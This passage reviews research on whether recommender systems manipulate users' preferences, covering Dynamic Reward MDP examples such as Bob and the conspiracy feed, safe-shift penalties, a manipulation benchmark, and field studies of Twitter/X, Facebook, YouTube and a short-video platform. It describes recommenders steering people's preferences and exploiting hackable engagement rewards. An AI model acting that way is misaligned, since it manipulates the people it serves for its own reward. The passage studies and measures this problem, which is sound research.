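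A user's later approval of a recommender's influence may rest on a mistake. Brown invents the case of Farah, who sees herself as a progressive Muslim but gets many recommendations aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, and limits contact with her conservative relatives. But the recommendations may reflect only her neighbourhood. Farah may fully endorse the change while being wrong about the reason for it. Brown therefore argues that recommenders should explain their choices and give users more control over them.

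A correct explanation would help Farah unless the influence had changed the standards she judges by. Someone who has learned to crave outrage may also have come to believe that only fools stay calm. They would now endorse what they once would have rejected, and a designer who asked them before and after the change would have to decide which answer counts.

### Three ways to judge the same history

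Carroll, Foote and colleagues make this choice explicit with a Dynamic Reward MDP, in which the person's reward function can change. It consists of

(S, Θ, A, T, R_θ)

S and A are the states and actions, as before. Θ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in, where a cognitive state includes their preferences, beliefs and moods. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the joint probability of the next state and the next cognitive state, so it includes the recommender's influence on the person. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, which measures how the person would evaluate an action while in that cognitive state, so the same recommendation can have several values.

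In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. These are his evaluations:

| Bob's cognitive state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose that Bob starts in his natural state and the system shows him conspiracies three times. The value of this history depends on which of his preferences the designer uses:

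| Preferences used | Show conspiracies three times | Do nothing three times |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |
| Current at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |
| Final | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |

A recommender that maximises clicks over time comes closest to scoring each step by the person's current preferences, because each click reflects what they prefer at that moment. This objective rewards influence whenever the later gains outweigh the initial loss. With two steps, showing Bob conspiracies is worth 0 and doing nothing is worth 20, so the system does nothing, but with three or more steps it converts him to conspiracy theories.

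Using final preferences makes the problem worse, since by then the user approves of whatever the system has induced. Even with a single step, converting Bob is worth 100 and leaving him alone is worth 10, and his original objection isn't counted.

Using Bob's initial preferences protects him here, but only because he starts in his natural state. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the designer learns his preferences, the best policy keeps him one. If he recovered by chance, the system would try to convert him again, against his current wishes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking him again later may not help, because he may report the preferences that the system has maintained.

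Using initial preferences doesn't even guarantee that a system will leave people's preferences alone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life if he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry, which changes his preferences, and his evaluation there is −10 at every step.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues argue that putting θ into the state and writing a single reward function that depends on it does not avoid the choice. In their view, this either adopts current preferences without justification or leaves open which preferences should be used to evaluate each step.

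Another objection is that the numbers must be wrong, because if Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should rate the first step far below −100. At −1,000, three showings would be worth −800 by his current preferences, and the system would not choose them. But the later Bob could then raise his own rating, and each could keep changing his rating to outweigh the other's. Adding their ratings together also assumes that a person's earlier and later selves share a common scale, which philosophers and economists dispute.

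### Identical numbers, opposite judgements

The Dynamic Reward MDP contains much more information than the click MDP, but it still can't always separate good influence from bad. Carroll, Foote and colleagues show this with the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news on the sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While tired, she doesn't want the nudge. After exercising, she has more energy and wants the trainer to keep nudging her, even when she is tired and objects.

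Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's, with "tired" in place of "natural" and "energised" in place of "conspiracy theorist". But many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. No rule that uses only the states, transitions and rewards can do both.

This argument relies on our judgements about the two stories, but some people would say that the trainer should respect Diana's wish to rest. The models also leave out facts that may explain the difference, such as whether the conspiracy theories are true. Carroll, Foote and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller description could help and suggest letting people evaluate changes in their preferences directly. They doubt that designers could collect everything relevant for a system as open-ended as a social media feed.

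They also propose a cautious rule that avoids choosing between a person's selves. A policy is unambiguously desirable if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among such policies, the designer picks one that can't be improved for one self without making it worse for another. The rule protects Bob, because his natural self rates three showings at −300 and doing nothing at 30. But Diana's numbers are the same, so the rule also forbids every nudge. It could also forbid the music if the listener disliked the first few songs enough.

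Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that doing nothing always passes this test and would often be the only option that does. They argue that systems can't avoid shaping preferences, so designers should set limits on how they do it. One of these limits concerns inner coherence. People have immediate wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of their identity, and general values, and a system should not set these against each other for long. If D_t measures how much they conflict at step t, the requirement is

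D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + … ≤ a chosen limit

This could distinguish the music case from the outrage case in the ordinary situation, where the angry reader also wants to be calm and productive. It would miss a reader whose goals and values had changed to match the anger, because they would no longer conflict with it.

Another limit requires reflective endorsement, meaning that people should not be too dissatisfied when they look back on what happened. Kanwal and Tran measure this by people's final preferences, which brings back the problem with relying on those preferences, since a fully converted Bob would be satisfied. Endorsement isn't the only safeguard, because they also want people's beliefs to have a sound basis and influence to be bounded. They call their formal model a sketch, and most of the work of measuring these quantities remains.

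### Safe shifts

A more practical approach is to list some changes in a user's preferences that seem acceptable and treat large departures from them as warnings. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) calls the acceptable changes "safe shifts" and uses two kinds: no change from the user's initial preferences, and "natural" shifts, defined as the changes that would occur if a recommender picked items at random.

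To use these before launch, a service has to predict preferences it can't observe. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues train a neural network on records of what users saw and chose. The network estimates each user's next preferences, and the designers assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices. The designers can then simulate how users would change under a recommender the service has never deployed.

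The method evaluates every chosen item separately by the user's current, initial and natural preferences. The simulation represents preferences and items as directions, written as angles. If all have length 1, an item's value is the cosine of the angle between it and the preference. Suppose a user starts at 130°, moves to 270° and chooses an item at 270°. The item's value is cos 0° = 1 by current preferences but cos 140° = −0.77 by initial ones, so the recommender has satisfied a preference that the user would have found unattractive at the start.

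The penalised recommenders maximise the sum of the three evaluations, with equal weights. The others maximise only engagement, which is the value by current preferences. Each score below is a total for one simulated user, averaged over 1,000 runs:

| Recommender | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
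| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, planning ahead increased engagement from 5.71 to 7.49, but users ended up choosing items that they would initially have valued at about zero. The long-horizon recommender concentrated users' preferences in one region, far from where they started. The myopic recommender had a similar but weaker effect. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender kept users' preference shifts much closer to both kinds of safe shift.

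Engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is below even that of the ordinary myopic recommender. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues describe this drop as slight, but a company would probably disagree. The penalised recommender was trained to maximise the sum, so the sum's rise from 6.33 to 16.05 shows that the training worked but does not by itself show that manipulation decreased. The researchers assessed that by looking at charts of how preferences moved.

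They also built the environment to reward manipulation. All users started with preferences near 130°, but users with preferences near 80° or 270° made more predictable choices, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting users' preferences toward those regions. The researchers say they chose a setup in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real settings may not have this property. The experiment is therefore evidence that a penalty can restrain manipulation when it increases engagement, but it doesn't show that manipulation increases engagement on real services.

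Those figures assume perfect knowledge of how users change. When the recommenders were trained on users simulated by the neural network instead, the penalty still raised the true sum from 3.36 to 15.52. But the network's estimate of the lower sum was 7.17, more than twice the true value. A service could have used these estimates to rank the two recommenders correctly, but it would have badly underestimated how far the worse one departed from safe shifts.

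### Is a random feed neutral?

The natural shifts depend on treating random recommendations as a stand-in for no recommender. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues would ideally compare users with people who could see and absorb all the available content and choose freely from it. Nobody can collect data on such people, so the researchers use random recommendations, which at least remove the recommender's control over what people see.

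Even a random feed influences people, and its effect depends on what publishers produce. If 60% of a news app's stories are about crime, a random feed is 60% crime, and readers may come to expect and want more of it. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) cites evidence that people tend to follow even random recommendations closely. In Jiang and colleagues' model, random recommendations still pushed users' interests to extremes.

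Other baselines are possible, including a chronological feed, a competitor's recommender, and not using any platform. Each could lead to different natural preferences, and so to a different verdict on the same recommender. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that choosing a baseline involves a value judgement, since people might become more polarised without the recommender too.

Even with a perfect baseline, the penalty would treat the music and the outrage alike, as a path-specific objective would. A listener given random songs from a large catalogue would rarely hear the new music and would probably never come to love it, so the penalty would discourage the app from introducing it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and that the penalty will therefore fall on some harmless recommenders. They intend a large departure from the safe shifts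 only as a reason to investigate, not as a definition of manipulation.

### A score for manipulation

Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, propose measures for comparing algorithms directly. Their benchmark first shows each simulated user every item on its own, records the chance of a click, and counts the items with the highest chances as the user's favourites. The benchmark then trains recommenders, lets them interact with the same users, and checks whether extra clicks go to the favourites or to other items.

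The Manipulation Score compares a ranked list with an unbiased ranking of the same items, which follows the user's initial preferences. Let C be the list's CTR and F the share of its clicks that go to favourites, and let C₀ and F₀ be the same quantities for the unbiased ranking. Then

score = exp( max{(F₀ − F)/(F₀ + F), 0} + max{(C − C₀)/(C + C₀), 0} )

The score is 1 if the list gets no more clicks than the unbiased ranking and at least as large a share of them on favourites. It can't exceed e², or about 7.4. Suppose the unbiased ranking has a CTR of 20%, with 80% of clicks on favourites, and another ranking has a CTR of 30%, with 40% on favourites. The two terms are 0.33 and 0.20, so the score is exp(0.53), or about 1.70.

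One experiment uses the decoy effect, in which an inferior option makes a similar but better one look more attractive. Simulated travellers choose between a fast, expensive form of transport, which is their favourite, and a slow, cheap one. The decoy is slightly slower and more expensive than the cheap option. When the favourite came first, the CTR was 25.6%, and half the clicks went to the favourite. When the cheap option and its decoy came first, the CTR rose to 26.4%, and the favourite's share of clicks fell to 24%.

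The decoy added the extra clicks, but most of that fall in the favourite's share probably came from moving it down the list, where travellers were less likely to look at it. With a different third option and no decoy, two rankings had the same CTR of 26.6%, but the favourite's share was 45% in one and 21% in the other.

For a more realistic test, Zhu and colleagues used a click model trained on web search records, with 35,000 queries. They trained three ranking algorithms on an equal mixture of unbiased lists and "greedy" lists, which put items in whatever order got the most clicks:

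| Ranking method | CTR | Share of clicks on favourites | Manipulation Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 19.6% | 83.8% | 1.00 |
| DeepFM | 20.1% | 74.7% | 1.12 |
| SetRank | 20.3% | 72.9% | 1.14 |
| LambdaFM | 20.1% | 71.9% | 1.15 |
| Greedy | 23.2% | 55.0% | 1.38 |

Each algorithm got more clicks than the unbiased ranking, but a smaller share of those clicks went to favourites. Training on more greedy lists generally strengthened both effects, so a recommender can learn manipulative patterns from an older system's logs. Zhu and colleagues conclude that recommenders can heavily manipulate real users, but this test simulated users with a click model. The published version of *Understanding or Manipulation* (2024) more cautiously states that a high CTR "does not necessarily mean" a better understanding of users' initial preferences.

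The score is flawed because a ranking that merely hides people's favourites can score high even if it loses clicks. For example, a ranking with a CTR of 10% and 40% of clicks on favourites scores exp(0.33), or about 1.40, against the same unbiased ranking as before. This ranking is bad for the users and the service, but it does not clearly manipulate anyone.

The benchmark's other measure, Preference Shift, compares ordered lists of a user's favourites before and after a series of recommendations, giving more weight to the top places. It is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. In a test with a model of players' choices in NetEase games, a recommender trained to maximise clicks produced a shift of 0.77, but one that always followed users' initial preferences produced 0.65. A score is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison.

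A large shift isn't necessarily bad either. Carroll, Chan and colleagues criticise the benchmark for treating any significant change in preferences as manipulation, and one of the benchmark's own experiments supports this criticism. The experiment uses a simulator much like that of Ie and colleagues, in which better content prolongs the session. A strategy that planned ahead got a CTR of 38.6%, compared with 36.3% for one that followed initial preferences. Only 28% of the planning strategy's clicks went to users' original favourites, compared with 67% for the other, and its Preference Shift was more than eight times as large. By the benchmark's measures it was more manipulative, but it got those clicks by steering users towards better content.

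## What has been observed on real platforms

Simulations have to assume how people respond to recommendations. Studies of real platforms can test those assumptions, but evidence for one claim often gets mistaken for evidence for another. Three claims need different tests:

- Ranking by engagement selects content that people value less. To test this, researchers can ask people about the posts that different rankings would show them.
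- Feeds change people's attitudes or habits. Here researchers need to assign feeds at random and measure people afterwards.
- A recommender has learned to change people because the change brings it more reward. This also requires evidence of what the recommender learned, and why.

Good field evidence shows that engagement ranking has selected political posts that people would rather not see. Experiments have found some small effects on attitudes and many null results, while effects on habits are easier to find. No public evidence shows that a deployed recommender has learned to change its users because doing so increases its reward.

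### What Twitter's ranking selected

If a feed is full of angry posts, the ranking may have selected them, or the user may have chosen to follow angry people. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, separated these explanations in an audit of Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users to install a browser extension, which collected the first ten tweets in each user's personalised timeline, which Twitter ranked by predicted engagement. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. This chronological timeline reflects the user's choice of accounts, so any difference between the two comes from the ranking.

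The users then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table gives the difference in answers between the engagement and chronological timelines in standard deviations (SD), where 1 SD is the typical spread of answers within the chronological timeline.

| Measure | Engagement ranking compared with chronological order |
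|---|---|
| Anger that the tweet expresses | +0.47 SD |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Anger that the reader feels | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness that the reader feels | +0.12 SD |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 SD |

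All these differences are statistically significant, and a language model that answered the questions about the tweets' content gave similar results.

The last two rows matter most for the click reward. Milli and colleagues report that in Twitter's own A/B tests, engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. So for political tweets, the ranking raised engagement while selecting tweets that people wanted less. If what people say they want is the true reward, this is the kind of reversal that makes a proxy reward hackable. For tweets as a whole, people slightly preferred what the engagement ranking chose, so the audit does not show that engagement ranking generally gives people what they don't want.

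Milli and colleagues also simulated a timeline ranked by users' stated preferences. They scored each of a user's roughly twenty tweets as 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This timeline contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement-ranked one, and its tweets were less partisan and hostile.

Ranking tweets by stated preference made the feed less partisan almost entirely by removing tweets from the other political side. It made the feed less hostile mainly by removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A recommender that ranked this way might therefore show people fewer opposing views. When tweets tied on stated preference, ranking the less hostile ones first greatly reduced attacks on the other side without adding more content from the reader's own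 side.

The simulation could only choose among about twenty tweets, half of which the engagement ranking had already picked, while a platform could search millions of posts for civil ones from the other side. The audit also covers only a single moment. Writers may already have learned to produce what ranks well, and people follow accounts that the ranking once showed them, so the algorithm influences the chronological timeline too. If so, the audit understates the total effect of engagement ranking.

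### Why replies may mislead a recommender

A later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests which part of the reward may be at fault. It followed 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 and asked them how much they cared about 19 basic human values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature. A language model rated how strongly posts expressed the same values. This made it possible to compare each person's values with the posts from accounts they followed, and with the posts that X was more likely to promote into their "For You" feed.

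The average rank correlation between people's own values and the posts of the accounts they followed was 0.30, on a scale where 1 means two lists have the same order and −1 means one reverses the other. The average correlation between their values and the values that X promoted was −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

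People mostly liked and reposted content that matched their values, but the values in posts they replied to correlated only weakly with their own, slightly negatively among Democrats (−0.07) and slightly positively among Republicans (0.06). People sometimes reply to argue. Replies made up under 7% of recorded engagement, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A recommender with those weights could count an argument as strong interest, show the user more posts like the one that started it, and so cause more arguments.

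This would be a feedback loop driven by a badly chosen weight, with no planning. Epstein and colleagues say that the explanation still needs a causal test. They also have little data on individual behaviour, with only 961 engagement events from 149 people. A mismatch in values doesn't prove that people disliked the posts, since someone who cares deeply about nature may still use X to follow football.

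### The 2020 election experiments

To find out whether feeds change people, researchers have to alter the feeds. The largest early attempt was a collaboration between academics and Meta during the 2020 US election. Its experiments measured outcomes including affective polarisation, the hostility people feel towards the opposing party.

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. But the researchers found no significant change over three months in affective polarisation, disagreement over issues, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

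*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a second experiment, with 23,377 Facebook users. For the treated group, the researchers demoted all content from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. Such sources supplied 36% of what the treated group saw, compared with 54% for the control group. None of eight attitude measures changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Here too, a rate and a total moved in opposite directions, as treated users engaged less with like-minded content in total but more often per like-minded post they saw.

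One reason for the null result may be that politics is a small part of Facebook, with political posts making up about 7% of the median American user's feed. Extreme echo chambers were also less common than many feared, as about a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources. When the experiment removed like-minded posts, posts from neutral sources replaced most of them, so participants saw only modestly more from the other side.

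Meta's involvement is a reasonable worry, but Nyhan and colleagues state that the company could not block publication and that the lead academics controlled the analysis. A bigger limitation is that the experiments changed the feeds of people who had already used the platforms for years, and did so for three months while their friends kept the usual ranking. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that a chronological feed still contains posts that other people found through the algorithm and reshared. The experiments are good evidence that changing one person's feed for a few months has little effect on political attitudes, but they can't show what would have happened if Facebook had never ranked anyone's feed.

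### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Turning a feed algorithm off could have no effect even if turning it on had a large one. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both changes in the summer of 2023, without X's cooperation. At the time, users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Roughly three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed before the experiment.

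| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD |
| Following conservative activists | +0.18 SD | −0.01 SD |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 SD | 0.00 SD |

The first three effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off are. For example, people who switched to the algorithmic feed were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. They were no more likely to identify as Republicans or to dislike the other party.

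Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organisations. People who were new to it started following conservative activists, whose posts then kept appearing even in a chronological feed. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed off it.

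In MDP terms, the recommendations changed the list of followed accounts, which is part of the state that the platform records, and this change outlasted the policy that caused it. This persistence also helps explain the earlier null results on Facebook, where users had already spent years building such lists under the algorithm.

Only 1,206 participants started on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it, so they may have responded differently than other users would have. The asymmetry remained after the researchers reweighted the data to match the groups on age, education and similar traits, but they could not measure traits such as a desire for control. The effects also seemed to occur mainly among Republicans and independents.

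The experiment also doesn't show why X's algorithm favoured conservative posts. Engagement ranking may have produced the tilt, since promoted posts had several times as many likes as posts in the chronological feed, but another rule chosen by the company may have done so instead. The result comes from one platform in 2023 and doesn't show that ranking for engagement makes people conservative.

### Changing what the feed contains

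Switching between a chronological and an algorithmic feed changes many things at once. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) changed only one type of post. A browser extension intercepted the X feeds of 1,256 Americans in the summer of 2024 and sent the feeds to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about 11% of participants' feeds.

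After three days of normal use, the extension spent a week either pushing hostile posts far down the feed or adding more of them. Participants then rated the opposing party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer hostile posts rated it 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, and those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Seeing fewer hostile posts also lowered anger by 5 points out of 100 while participants were using the feed, but the researchers found no lasting effect on emotions.

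Both effects on the thermometer are small, and their margins of error only just exclude zero. But they go in opposite directions, as expected if the posts caused them. Most participants didn't notice any change to their feeds, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

This experiment is evidence that the content of a feed can affect how people feel about their opponents. It is weaker evidence against engagement ranking, because polarising people slightly more did not clearly increase engagement in it. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. The intervention had no significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent on X.

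Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tried the approach for longer and on more platforms. Their extension changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers between September 2024 and February 2025. A control group kept the normal ranking, and the others got one of five alternatives:

- One moved up posts that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
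- Another did the same and also moved down insults and outrage.
- A third replaced political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.
- A fourth replaced them with political posts that a language model expected both sides to find valuable.
- The last added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum.

Averaged over all five, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees. The full index of affective polarisation fell by only 0.03 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5 degrees with a long-run increase of about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States. They found no effects on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

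Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X, so a less polarising feed does not always reduce engagement. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences. A feed that is better for society may be less pleasant to use, and a designer who wanted to reward both social benefit and user experience would have to decide how to weigh them.

Stray and colleagues expect that the effects would be larger if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because writers would adapt to it and the ranking would also apply on phones. That is plausible, but no experiment of this kind can confirm it. So far, replacing a whole ranking system has not detectably changed affective polarisation, while changing specific content has shifted it by a degree or two.

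### YouTube and the "rabbit hole"

Critics accuse YouTube more often than any other platform of leading people to extremes. The review *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds* traces the idea to an opinion piece by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who called YouTube "the great radicalizer" because its suggestions seemed to push viewers towards more extreme versions of whatever they had watched. Some early audits supported this, including one that found that YouTube's recommendations often led from milder far-right channels to more extreme ones. The review adds that YouTube changed its algorithm around 2019, and that some later evidence suggests it began to steer viewers away from extreme content.

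Later studies gave more weight to viewers' own choices. Milli and colleagues cite several that found people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. Viewers who already want such videos can find them without a recommendation.

An audit with automated accounts ("sock puppets") removes the viewer's choice. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 such accounts. YouTube recommended videos that matched each account's politics, and for right-leaning accounts the match became closer as the account followed more recommendations. A growing share of recommendations came from extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic channels, especially for right-leaning accounts, although the recommendations did not become meaningfully more extreme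 in ideology.

Sock puppets can show what YouTube recommends, but not how the recommendations affect people's choices or opinions. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports four experiments on two political issues with just under 9,000 participants. They chose videos on a site that looked like YouTube, where the researchers controlled how partisan the recommendations were. More partisan recommendations had no detectable short-term effect on attitudes. The researchers could not rule out slower effects, or effects on a small number of vulnerable people.

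Together, these studies indicate that mass radicalisation by recommendation is unlikely, at least over short periods and in the years they cover. They don't fully separate viewers' choices from the algorithm's influence, because a viewer may have subscribed to a channel after YouTube recommended it. The experiment on X showed that users do follow accounts because of the algorithm. Counting every visit through a subscription as the viewer's own choice could therefore understate the recommender's influence.

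### A campaign that retrained the recommender

Effects on habits are easier to detect than effects on opinions because platforms record habits. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) report on a field experiment that followed a full loop from recommendation to behaviour and back to the recommender. One of China's largest short-video platforms, with over 400 million daily users, ran a campaign to get people to stop watching so late at night. It asked 28 celebrities to record short, friendly videos telling viewers it was time to go to sleep.

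For one week in spring 2022, the platform gave these videos a small advantage in the feeds of randomly chosen users between 1 and 5 a.m.:

score = usual personalised score + b

The bonus b stopped once a reminder had appeared in a user's feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users each from the treatment and control groups. About 18% of the treatment users and 2% of the control users received a reminder.

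The campaign backfired. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% during the week, and use stayed higher for several weeks after the bonus ended.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated how much some people liked celebrity videos and rarely showed them any, so it got little evidence that could correct the mistake. The reminders supplied that evidence. People watched them, and the recommender updated its estimates and showed more celebrity content, which kept people on the app. A contextual bandit avoids this problem by deliberately trying items whose appeal is uncertain, and the campaign happened to have the same effect.

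Because assignment was random, the campaign very likely caused the increase, though the explanation is less certain. Luo and colleagues describe the process as discovering preferences that people already had, but the reminders and the videos that followed could also have created a new taste for celebrity content. In both cases people watch more celebrity videos and the recommender raises its estimate, so it is hard to tell from viewing records alone whether the estimate of the hidden user state θ improved or θ itself changed. The effect is also surprisingly large for a bonus that could bring each person at most one video, so a replication would be valuable.

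Whichever explanation is right, employees chose the bonus, intending the opposite effect, and the algorithm learned from what happened next. The recommender did not plan the change. The experiment shows that a recommender can lock in a change in habits that someone else started, but not that a recommender caused such a change to earn more reward.

### What would show that a recommender learned to change people

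To establish that a recommender has learned to change its users because doing so increases its reward, researchers would need to show three things about the same system: its recommendations change what people want or believe, that change brings more reward later, and the system makes those recommendations because of the later reward. An experiment on users can establish the effects on people and on later clicks, but the reason for the recommendations depends on how the company trained the system.

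A platform could run a direct test by training two recommenders on the same data, one that receives credit for later clicks and one that receives credit only for the current click, and assigning users to them at random. Suppose the first recommender gets fewer clicks early on because it shows frightening crime stories, its readers then report more anxiety in surveys, and the anxious readers click more. The platform could then retrain that recommender without credit for those later clicks. If it stopped showing the crime stories, that would be strong evidence that it had shown them because of the later clicks.

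So far, researchers have seen recommenders learn to tamper with their users only in simulations. Spotify's podcast recommender, Pinterest's recommender with downstream rewards and YouTube's REINFORCE recommender all improved when recommendations were credited for users' later behaviour, but the published results don't show whether the systems found what people already liked or changed what they liked. Surveys would be essential to tell the difference, because a rise in clicks is equally consistent with both.

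Outside researchers can rarely run even the test that companies could. A browser extension can reorder the posts a platform sends, but it can't retrain the recommender that chose them. Piccardi and colleagues had no access to X's full stock of posts, so to add hostile ones, they had to take them from other participants' feeds. Stray and colleagues could not change what people saw in phone apps. Gauthier and colleagues note that a platform may change its algorithm during a study without telling anyone. Even Luo and colleagues, who had detailed data from the platform, did not learn the size of the bonus.

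The weights in published code show which predicted responses count towards a post's score, but not what data trained the predictions or which versions of the model the company rejected. The rejected versions matter because long A/B tests can favour models that change users, even if those models are myopic. To check whether this happened, an outsider would need the company's records of past tests, including what the losing models recommended.

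The lack of evidence therefore only weakly suggests that it doesn't happen. But there is also limited reason to expect it, since most deployed recommenders give little or no credit for clicks far in the future.

### What the courts have decided

Courts can order companies to hand over internal documents that researchers never see, but they rule on legal liability rather than on whether a recommender hacked its reward. In 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case about social media addiction, and in June the court refused to overturn the verdict.

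Negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. The verdict shows that the jury thought the companies should have done more to protect a user from foreseeable harm. A jury can reach that verdict without deciding what an algorithm maximises. Features such as autoplay and endless scrolling can keep someone on an app whatever the ranking formula is, and a company can be negligent about a myopic recommender as well as a far-sighted one. The verdict also concerns harm to one person, so it doesn't measure the average effect on users, which the feed experiments estimate.

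California's 2024 law on addictive feeds also does not address recommenders' objectives. It restricts the feeds that platforms may show to minors without a parent's consent, and it defines an addictive feed mainly by whether the platform uses information about the user to select or order posts. This definition covers recommenders with γ = 0 and γ = 0.999 alike, but generally not a chronological list of posts from accounts the user chose to follow. A court can therefore rule on the law, as one did in August 2026, without determining what any feed has learned to do.
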